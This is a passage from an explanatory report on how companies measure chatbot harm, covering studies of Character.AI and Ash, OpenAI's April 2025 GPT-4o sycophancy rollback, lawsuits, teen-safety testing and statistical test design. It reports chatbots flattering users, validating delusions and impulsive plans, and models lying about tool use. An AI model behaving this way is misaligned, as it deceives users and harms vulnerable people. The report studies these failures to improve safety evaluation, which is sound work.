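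Although the study covers a year, its most important evidence comes from a single survey. The researchers used that survey to measure later chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing, and they didn't ask about time with other people at the start of the study. This leaves plenty of room for *reverse causation*, where the supposed effect is really the cause. For example, a woman whose closest friend moves abroad halfway through the year might see fewer people, feel worse and start talking to a chatbot in the evenings. Her answers would fit the theory that chatbots displace human company, even though she turned to the chatbot because she had already lost that company.

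Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. People with higher wellbeing and more intensive use were less likely to return. The researchers used a standard statistical method to correct for this, but it can't remove bias from differences they didn't measure.

The follow-up also tested how well retention reflects purpose. The odds of still using Character.AI after a year were nearly twice as high for people whose initial intensity of use was one standard deviation higher. But people who began mainly for companionship were about as likely to continue as everyone else, with an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.81 to 1.31). In the earlier survey, purpose distinguished users with lower wellbeing from the rest, but a company tracking retention would have seen almost no difference between people who came mainly for companionship and those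 who didn't.

### More use and better functioning on Ash

The best observational evidence for engagement comes from Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. Users were also more satisfied with their relationships and left home slightly more often. Agreement with the statement "I have special abilities that others do not", a check for inflated self-perception, did not change.

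They then tested whether people who used Ash more were doing better in week four, after adjusting for how they were doing at the start. The table shows how much of the remaining variation each measure of use explained. "Working alliance" is the feeling that Ash and the user are pursuing agreed goals.

| Week-four measure | Active days | Sessions | Minutes | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 1.05% | 0.97% | 0.86% | 0.27% |
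| Relationship satisfaction | 1.15% | 1.00% | 0.92% | 0.14% |
| Sleep quality | 1.11% | 0.88% | 0.71% | 0.19% |
| Days out of the home | 0.64% | 0.76% | 0.58% | 0.22% |
| Working alliance | 2.15% | 1.91% | 1.98% | 1.63% |

Active days, sessions and minutes all predicted better functioning. The number of messages predicted a stronger working alliance but none of the four measures of functioning. Van Swearingen and colleagues conclude that encouraging people to return regularly may help more than encouraging long conversations, which is close to an argument for using retention as a measure of benefit.

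The associations are small, though. Ten more active days went with about 0.27 more points of life satisfaction out of 10. The contrast with messages is also weaker than it sounds, because the associations for messages were in the same direction, and the one with life satisfaction narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061). The researchers did not test whether active days predicted functioning significantly better than messages did.

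The study also had no control group. People often look for help when they feel especially bad, and many feel better a month later whatever they do. Reverse causation could explain the link with active days, since someone who has started sleeping well may find it easier to keep up a daily habit. All four authors had ties to Slingshot AI. Two were employees, one received a stipend from the company for the research, and the fourth disclosed payment or funding from it.

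The sample included only people who answered the survey in week four, which creates a risk of *survivorship bias*, the error that comes from measuring only those who stayed. If half of all users improve by one point and half get worse by one point, the true average change is zero. But if 60% of those who improved answer the later survey and only 40% of those who got worse do, the survey will show an average gain of 0.2 points. The bias could also run the other way if people stop using the app once they feel well. The people in the study were also unusually active, with a median of 19 active days out of 28, compared with 11 in a random sample of users who had also opened the app in the fourth week.

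The recorded minutes are also a doubtful measure of use. The median total was 2,341 minutes, or about 84 minutes a day, but the median number of messages was only 510. Many of those minutes may have passed with the app open but unused, even though the researchers capped each session at two hours.

The associations on Ash and Character.AI are about equally small but point in opposite directions. On Ash, the correlation between active days and life satisfaction is about +0.1, equivalent to 1% of the variation. On Character.AI, the direct and indirect links between intensity and wellbeing at the follow-up add up to about −0.08. The difference could come from the products, since Ash encourages people to set goals and act on them outside the app, or equally from who uses each product and who answers the surveys. Neither study shows what would happen if a company changed its chatbot so that the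 same people used it more.

### Finding what a trial would miss

Observation is much better than experiments at discovering that a problem exists. At the rates on Claude.ai, 1.5 million conversations would include about 1,140 with severe potential for reality distortion and 250 with severe potential for action distortion. At the same rates, the 31,857 conversations in the four-week ChatGPT trial would include about 24 of the first kind and 5 of the second, spread over nine groups, which is far too few to compare one version of a chatbot with another.

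Researchers who run a trial also have to decide beforehand what to measure. Sharma and colleagues instead had a model group similar conversations and describe what they had in common, without anyone reading a particular user's messages. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or helped with. They often regretted it immediately, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." In another group of about 50, people had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of them. Researchers could not ethically study such cases in a trial if it meant assigning someone with a persecution delusion to a chatbot that confirms it.

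Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see dependence that built up across conversations. Phang and colleagues linked conversations by user and fitted a trend to each power user with at least 14 days of activity. Signs of emotional involvement stayed level or declined for most of these users but rose for a small group. The researchers didn't know enough about this group to tell whether ChatGPT or something else in their lives had caused the rise.

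## A documented failure: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o to all ChatGPT users after it did well in an A/B test, then rolled it back within days because it flattered people so heavily. OpenAI published an account on 2 May 2025, a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. The two accounts agree on the outline but differ on what the company knew beforehand and how far the rollback solved the problem.

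### OpenAI's account

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into a single model. The April changes involved fresher data, the chatbot's memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a flattering reply scores 0.20 lower than a frank one on the main reward. If the thumbs data raise its relative score by 0.15 and another change raises it by 0.10, either change alone still leaves the frank reply ahead. Together they put the flattering reply 0.05 ahead, and training makes it more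 likely. Testing each change separately would miss the problem.

The combined model did well on most offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company also had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' doubts because users had reacted well.

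The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, then changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What employees told the *New York Times*

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions and picked the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, a version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's post says only that test users liked the model, so the claim about daily returns comes only from the employees. Neither account gives the size of the test or of the effects.

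Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged the problem in testing, unless the discussion stayed outside the formal review. If the employees are right, the company overruled a specific warning rather than a vague feeling.

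The accounts also differ on the version OpenAI restored. OpenAI described it as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a March update called GG, which was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. A milder form of the problem therefore remained in the default model for months.

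Complaints from OpenAI's most vocal users helped persuade the company to withdraw HH, which had told one of them that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Mockery can expose flattery that blatant, but subtler flattery may go unnoticed, so the case is weak evidence of how common such failures are. Even if GPT-4o's five updates were a random sample, one failure among them would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 0.5% to 72%.

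### What each measurement could have revealed

| Evidence before the launch | Result | What it could reveal about sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Little, because no release test tracked it |
| Safety evaluations | High scores | Little, because most covered malicious users |
| Thumbs-ups and choices between two answers | Favoured HH | Little, because people often like flattery |
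| Daily returns | Reportedly higher | Little, because both usefulness and flattery can raise them |
| Expert testers | "Slightly off" | A real warning, though possibly a vague one |

The thumbs-ups were especially weak evidence because OpenAI had also trained the model to get them. Daily returns were a separate measurement, like the engagement figures that showed the twelfth version of Meta's social chatbots had failed. But participants in the trials of sycophantic advice also said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that took their side.

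An invented example shows how little a good A/B result can say about sycophancy. Suppose that 10% of candidate models are seriously sycophantic, and that 90% of these do well in an A/B test, compared with 80% of the others. After a good result, the chance that a candidate is sycophantic is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.80} \approx 11\%,$$

which is slightly higher than before the test. Now suppose that expert testers object to 60% of sycophantic candidates and 10% of the others, whatever the A/B result. If they object to this one, the chance becomes

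$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.90 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.10} \approx 43\%.$$

With these numbers, the good A/B result does nothing to offset the testers' doubts. Those doubts would be much weaker evidence if the testers objected to nearly everything, so a company should record how often their objections proved right.

A direct test of sycophancy would probably have caught the problem without involving any users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A tester could, for example, show the model a weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and count how often it praises only the user's. If the old version did this for 10% of 1,000 plans and the new version for 20%, the difference would be more than six times its standard error. OpenAI could also have added the missing measure of flattery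 to its A/B test by running a classifier on the conversations.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that OpenAI launched the update because AI researchers tend to trust measured scores, which they are good at improving, more than gut feeling. The company had many good scores, while a few people felt uneasy about the model. Lambert rejects the view that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose, and reports that the people who train chatbots' behaviour at leading companies aren't thinking about retention at all.

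That may be true, but a company can select a flattering model without anyone intending it. It's enough for someone else to choose among the finished candidates partly by how often users return. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that daily and weekly returns had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025.

### A safer model that some users liked less

In its May 2025 post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a model's launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence against the model came from proxy measures or testers' judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to have volunteers try some models before launch. Under this rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the launch of HH. But OpenAI gave no threshold for blocking a launch, so outsiders can't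 easily check whether it follows the rule.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. In its system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI claimed significant progress in minimising sycophancy. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the charity Common Sense Media compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

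Experts considered GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, but some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Altman said the company would consider how many people used GPT-4o when deciding when to retire it.

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to the *New York Times*, he told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year's end. The goal was compatible with OpenAI's statement two months earlier, which rejected time spent as a measure of success but accepted return visits, and the company could also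 meet it by attracting new customers. But it gave staff an incentive to make the chatbot more appealing again, and users could soon choose a "friendly" personality.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *ChatGPT Coached Her Off the Pills, Suit Says* (2026). Shortly before, OpenAI said 0.1% of users still used it every day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put daily users in the hundreds of millions, so the true number may have been several times higher.

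### Changes to OpenAI's release tests

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to GPT-5 that it released on 3 October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* says the update produced 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI also created new test questions about emotional reliance and mental health, and used a language model to check whether the answers broke its policies. Its system card for GPT-5.1 says the standard safety review before a release now covers both subjects, which OpenAI had not required in April.

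It is less clear how bad a score has to be to stop a launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live-1, a voice model, reported a score of 0.82 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.88 for the existing voice model. If the score is the share of acceptable replies, unacceptable replies rose from 12% to 18%. OpenAI called this a slight regression. The score for self-harm improved from 0.89 to 0.96.

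OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing voice models handled badly, so the failure rates should be much lower in ordinary conversations. But choosing such cases should also have favoured the new model, which makes its lower score on emotional reliance more worrying.

### What lawsuits allege about engagement

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits argue that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that the company relaxed its safeguards on conversations about self-harm. One of their lawyers told TIME (2025) that this was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

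Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, according to the plaintiffs' summary of *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025). The update came two weeks later, so it can't have contributed to his death, though earlier versions of GPT-4o could have. OpenAI disputes that it was responsible. According to the Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company says that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years and that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources.

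Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases justify an investigation, but we can't tell from them how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT, or with a less flattering chatbot. HH was available for only about four days, so any harm from sycophancy over those months probably came mostly from GG and other versions that people used for longer.

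Later lawsuits make broader claims about OpenAI's motives. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company built GPT-4o to maximise engagement, and quotes its admission about the model's skewed responses. In that admission, OpenAI acknowledged a mistake but not a plan to maximise engagement. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states that sued on 14 October 2026 also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and build dependency.

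The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) supports a similar claim with press reports and published studies. It cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", although "yes" is often the right answer. It also cites the four-week ChatGPT trial, in which heavier users were lonelier, but participants in that trial chose how long to talk.

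OpenAI's internal records could provide better evidence. The A/B results for HH would show how much daily use rose, and internal messages might show whether that gain influenced the launch. In June 2026, New York's attorney general served a subpoena on the company as part of a multistate investigation. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) reports that the subpoena demands documents on user engagement and retention, and Ynet's *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that it also covers sycophancy.

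### The 2026 assessment of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers on 18 August 2026, and rated it an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a specific health professional or general medical help. Testers then used the same prompts in both periods.

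| What the reply did | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute correctly reports in its summary that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four warranted referrals, but ChatGPT had missed nearly as many before. If the prompts are independent, the three-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 4.3 points. The ten-point fall in hotline mentions is harder to explain by chance.

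The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two periods, so the new teen settings may not have caused the differences. It also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. The institute discloses that part of its funding comes from AI companies, including makers of some of the products it tests.

A change in the use of questions shows how hard it is to judge safety from signs of engagement. Nearly all replies to the crisis prompts contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards. Many of the questions were safety checks, such as asking whether the teenager felt faint, although critics often see follow-up questions as a way to prolong conversations. The newer replies still invited teenagers to keep talking, even when a tester described symptoms of psychosis.

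In another conversation, a tester described hearing voices and going four days without sleep. ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two responses the tester preferred, as feedback on a new version. Someone in that state might well choose the response that confirms a delusion, and OpenAI would record the choice as approval.

OpenAI objected to the institute's methods, including over how long parents' accounts had been linked. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) also reports that the company's own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s during the period. Both findings could be right. In the institute's tests, hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on prompts about substance use, so the overall change depends on what teenagers ask about. More displays could also mean that more teenagers were in distress. A better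 measure would be how often ChatGPT mentioned a hotline in conversations where one was needed.

Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November 2026 for at least $2.035 billion, alleging among other things that the teen version fails to alert parents and that teenagers can easily bypass its safeguards. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to earlier state lawsuits by pointing to protections such as parental controls and break reminders. The institute's testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats with more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with almost 400 prompts when they split the sessions across several chats.

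## Measuring harm directly in an experiment

A company that doubts its proxies can try to count the harm itself. How hard this is depends mostly on how rare the harm is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides some of the best public figures. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group. OpenAI called these initial estimates and warned that they could change a lot as its methods improve. By the time of OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week. At the 2025 rates, at least 700,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania every week, and at least 1.5 million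 would show signs of heightened attachment.

Many of the people counted in these figures would be unwell whether or not they used a chatbot, so a company needs an experiment to learn how a change to its product affects them.

### How many users a test needs

Suppose a company hopes that a change will make fewer people attached to its chatbot, reducing the share from $p_1 = 0.15\%$ to $p_2 = 0.12\%$. The number of users it needs in each group is

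$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 235{,}000.$$

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, which means the test will detect a real fall of this size four times out of five.

For a rare harm with a starting rate of $p$, and a change that reduces it by a proportion $r$, the formula is close to

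$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(2 - r)}{r^2\,p}.$$

Detecting the same proportional change in a harm that is half as common therefore takes twice as many users. Detecting a one-fifth drop in the rate of signs of psychosis or mania, from a starting rate of 0.07%, takes about 504,000 users per group. Larger effects take far fewer users to detect, and a change that halved the rate of attachment would take about 31,000 per group.

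The harm a company most wants to prevent may be even rarer. If one in ten attached users gets a bad reply during the week, that is 0.015% of all users, and detecting a 20% drop in that rate takes about 2.35 million users per group. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but most products don't, and even OpenAI has to share its users among many experiments.

OpenAI measured undesired replies in sensitive conversations during its A/B tests, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). It warned that the results had "wide error bars" because such replies are rare and the tests were fairly small. The only result with high statistical confidence was an improvement in how GPT-5.1 Thinking handled emotional reliance. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed to get worse on emotional reliance and slightly better on mental health, but either result could have been due to chance.

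### When the classifier makes mistakes

Nobody can read every conversation in a test this size, so companies use automatic classifiers. Let $s$ be the share of real cases that a classifier finds and $f$ the share of other users that it wrongly flags. The share of users it flags is then

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1 - p).$$

With $s = 80\%$ and $f = 0.1\%$, the classifier flags 0.220% of users in the control group and 0.196% in the group with the change. The real difference of 0.030 percentage points shrinks to 0.024, and false alarms, which make up 45% of the flagged users in the control group, add noise. The company therefore needs about 566,000 users per group instead of 235,000.

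Adding more users can make up for these errors as long as the errors are the same in both groups. But the change being tested may alter the errors in just the group that receives it. For example, the old version of a chatbot might use pet names, and the classifier might have learned to treat them as a sign of attachment. If the new version stops using them, the classifier might find only 60% of the attached users in that group. The share of flagged users would fall from 0.220% to 0.190%, even if as many people were attached as before. With 566,000 users per group, this difference is about 3.5 times its standard error, so the company would confidently report an improvement that hadn't happened.

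The error can also make a good change look bad. If a chatbot starts asking people how they are coping, some may disclose suicidal thoughts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The classifier then finds more cases in the group using the changed chatbot, although nobody is worse off. Running the classifier only on users' messages would solve the problem with the pet names but not this one, because changing what the chatbot writes also changes what users write.

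The company can check by having people label conversations from both groups without telling them which version produced each one. If it knows $s$ and $f$ for each group, it can recover the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

Estimating $s$ is the hard part because the missed cases are scattered among a huge number of harmless conversations. In a group of a million users, the classifier above would miss 300 of the 1,500 real cases. If clinicians checked 10,000 of the users it hadn't flagged, they would expect to find three missed cases. A count of three is consistent with anything from about 60 to 875 missed cases in the whole group, so the classifier might be finding anywhere from 58% to 95% of the real cases. Clinicians can narrow this range by mostly checking users who scored just below the classifier's threshold, where missed cases should be more common.

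Human labels also contain errors. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies in difficult mental health conversations were acceptable. If about half of the replies were acceptable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time.

### Other outcomes and other groups of users

This table applies the same formulas to some alternatives to counting attachment among all users. The rates for regret and for higher-risk users are invented.

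| What the test measures | Change to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of attachment among all users, perfect classifier | 0.15% to 0.12% | 235,000 |
| Signs of attachment among all users, imperfect classifier | 0.15% to 0.12% | 566,000 |
| Signs of attachment among higher-risk users, perfect classifier | 1.5% to 1.2% | 23,000 |
| Regret about following the chatbot's advice | 10% to 9% | 13,500 completed surveys |
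| Average wellbeing | 0.05 standard deviations | 6,300 completed surveys |

Surveys need far fewer people because everybody has some level of wellbeing and regret is fairly common. They can also pick up effects that never appear in a conversation, and the company can ask about regret once people know how the advice turned out. But if only one person in ten replies, the company has to invite 63,000 people per group to measure wellbeing. It should also invite people who have stopped using the chatbot, to avoid survivorship bias. Even then, a survey average can stay the same while a few people suffer badly.

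Focusing on higher-risk users is another way to reduce the number. The table assumes that 5% of users account for half of all cases, which makes attachment ten times as common among them as among users overall. The company has to identify these people from what it knew before the test, because the change being tested could affect their behaviour and therefore who counts as high-risk. Time spent is a poor way to choose them, because most heavy users of ChatGPT show few signs of emotional involvement. A test limited to higher-risk users also doesn't measure the effect on the other half of cases.

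Analyzing groups of users separately can reveal problems that don't show in the overall result. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) simulated 30 A/B tests using data from a short-video app and divided users into five groups by how active they were. The best short-term metrics moved in the same direction as the long-run outcome in 97% of the tests. Within the groups, however, they moved in the opposite direction to the overall long-run effect 68% of the time. The data covered only 7,176 people, so much of that disagreement may be due to chance, which is a problem for any analysis that splits users into small groups.

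Some harms take months to develop. A holdout can catch them by keeping a change from a randomly chosen group for months or years after everyone else gets it. Facebook needed a two-year holdout to learn that removing quality corrections made people less active. Long tests also help detect rare harms because cases accumulate. If a harm affects 0.02% of users each month, about 0.24% will have experienced it after a year, so a year-long test needs roughly a twelfth as many users as a one-month test to detect the same proportional change.

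To run a holdout, the company has to keep an old version working while its other products change, and people in the holdout may try the new version on a friend's phone or switch to a competitor. Holdouts are also a bad way to test safety fixes, since they keep a fix from some people for a year. They make more sense for features with uncertain effects, such as a chatbot's memory or a more expressive voice.

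### Testing before anyone is exposed

Scripted tests put nobody at risk, and a company can include as many dangerous situations as it likes. In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in mental health crises. Finding that many crises in real use would take an enormous sample. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises, but some still struggled with stories and roleplay about suicide.

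OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that scores on deliberately hard cases don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. Such scores also don't reliably show the size of an improvement. OpenAI's figures for its October 2025 update let us compare difficult scripted conversations with real use. In this comparison, a "bad reply" is one that didn't fully meet OpenAI's standards.

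| Subject | Fall in bad replies on hard tests | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% |

The tests correctly predicted the direction of the change for all three subjects but overestimated the improvement in two of them. However, OpenAI was introducing other safeguards at about the same time, so the figures for real use don't isolate the new model's effect.

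OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test closer to real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow it to use their data, and removes identifying details and the old model's last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and a classifier checks it for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. OpenAI recorded its predictions before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking so it could compare them with what happened afterwards.

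Across several releases, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 messages, the estimate might be 15 or 6.7. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when a behaviour's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from challenging prompts. OpenAI has since included such estimates in its system card for GPT-5.5.

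This is a big improvement on hard tests for predicting how often a model will misbehave. But a fall from 0.15% to 0.12% is a change of a factor of only 1.25, which is smaller than the method's typical error. OpenAI also says the simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Since the new model writes only one reply, which no user reads, the method can't detect dependence or any other effect on people.

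### Ruling out an increase in harm

Most changes to a chatbot have nothing to do with safety, and for these changes a company only needs to know that harm hasn't risen. An ordinary test that finds no statistically significant increase doesn't establish this, so that result alone isn't enough to justify releasing the change.

Suppose each group has 20,000 users, and the company finds 30 cases of harm in the control group and 36 in the group with the new version. The difference is 0.03 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to +0.11. The difference isn't significant, but the data are consistent with a rise in harm of more than 70%. If the new version really did increase harm by 20%, a test of this size would miss it almost nine times out of ten. Under this rule, a company also benefits from running a worse experiment, because the fewer users it tests, the less likely it is to find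 a significant increase.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that on difficult prompts about hate, the share of unsafe replies rose from 9.6% with the previous model to 17.3%. OpenAI described the two models as comparable because the difference wasn't statistically significant. A smaller rise for sexual content, from 14.3% to 19.4%, was significant. For emotional reliance, OpenAI reported that the declines on its scripted tests weren't significant and that it "did not observe an increase" in undesirable replies during online experiments. It didn't report the number of users or a confidence interval, so outsiders can't tell how large an increase those experiments could have missed.

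A non-inferiority test avoids this mistake by making the company show that any increase is small. Before the test, it chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest increase in harm that it would accept. It then releases the change only if the whole confidence interval lies below the margin:

$$(\hat{p}_{\text{new}} - \hat{p}_{\text{old}}) + 1.96 \times \text{standard error} < \delta.$$

In the example above, the interval reaches +0.11 points. With a margin of 0.03 points, the new version fails, and the company has to collect more data or give up the change. If the two versions are in fact equally safe, the number of users needed for an 80% chance of passing is

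$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2},$$

or about 261,000 per group when $p$ is 0.15%. A margin of 0.0075 points, which allows harm to rise by only 5%, takes 16 times as many, or about 4.2 million.

Choosing the margin is both a moral and a statistical decision. For a billion weekly users, a margin of 0.03 points means accepting that up to 300,000 more people a week might show signs of attachment. A company might reasonably accept that increase for mild signs, but not for suicide attempts. If it can't run a test large enough for the margin it wants, it has to rely on other evidence, such as scripted tests and expert judgement, and admit that the experiment couldn't show whether any increase in harm was within that margin.

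Small increases can also add up. If a company compares each new version only with the previous one and allows harm to rise by up to 10%, ten releases that each raise it by 10% will make harm 2.6 times as common. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one prevents this. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.1 Instant, which seemed worse on emotional reliance than the October 2025 model but better than the August one.

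### Blending a proxy with the outcome

Companies often have a precise measurement of something they care about only indirectly and a noisy measurement of what they really want. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes using a weighted average of the two. If $\hat{P}$ is the measured effect on the proxy and $\hat{Y}$ the measured effect on the north-star metric, the company launches a change when

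$$\hat{Z} = a\hat{P} + (1-a)\hat{Y}$$

is significantly above zero. The best weights depend on the size of the test. For reasonably large tests, they are approximately proportional to

$$\left(\Sigma + (1 + z^2)\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma.$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how the true effects on the two metrics varied across past experiments, and $\Gamma$ describes how closely each followed the true effect on the north star. $\Omega$ is the noise from individual users, $n$ is the number of users per group, and $z$ is the threshold for significance. As $n$ grows, the noise term approaches zero and the weight shifts entirely to the north star.

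Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix A/B tests with 50 treatment arms, using clicks as a proxy for plays. With fewer than about two million users per group, the method put all the weight on clicks. Clicks got 52% of the weight at the median size of five million and about 10% at 25 million, with the rest going to plays. The blend had higher expected returns than either metric alone, although clicks alone still did better than plays alone at every size.

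Relying entirely on a proxy gets riskier as tests get larger. Chou simulated changes with no effect on the north star and counted how often each rule would launch them. In Chou's main settings, the true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8. With those settings, a rule based only on the proxy would launch about 28% of these changes with 1,000 users per group and about 45% with 20,000. The share rises because a larger test detects smaller movements in the proxy, including ones unrelated to the north star.

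A safety team could treat prevented harm as its north star. The proxy wouldn't have to be engagement. It could be the share of replies that a classifier rates as flattering, for example, which is common enough to measure precisely. Take the invented chatbot with 89 serious harms per 100,000 users, where effects on harm have a reliability of about 0.10 in a test of that size. Suppose that reducing flattery has a reliability of 0.76, that its true effects have a correlation of 0.6 with preventing harm, and that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. With each effect measured in units of its typical size, Chou's formula gives these weights:

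| Users per group | Weight on flattery | Weight on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 million | 72% | 28% |
| 10 million | 23% | 77% |

The correlation has to come from past experiments that tested the same kind of change and measured both flattery and harm. Few companies have many such experiments. Zalando's archive of 262 experiments was barely enough to compare proxies for profit.

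Even with good data, the blend should not replace a guardrail. With 100,000 users per group, a large enough fall in flattery could get a change approved even if measured harm had risen by a quarter, because the blend gives harm so little weight. This is reasonable when choosing the most promising of several safety fixes, since most of that measured rise is probably noise. But it is a poor way to decide whether a change is safe to release, so the team should make that decision by testing harm separately against its own margin.

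### Users who leave for a less safe product

One objection to ignoring engagement is that a safer chatbot protects only the people who keep using it. If a company's chatbot becomes colder or refuses more requests, some of its most vulnerable users may move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. The company would then measure less harm among its remaining users, even though total harm might have risen.

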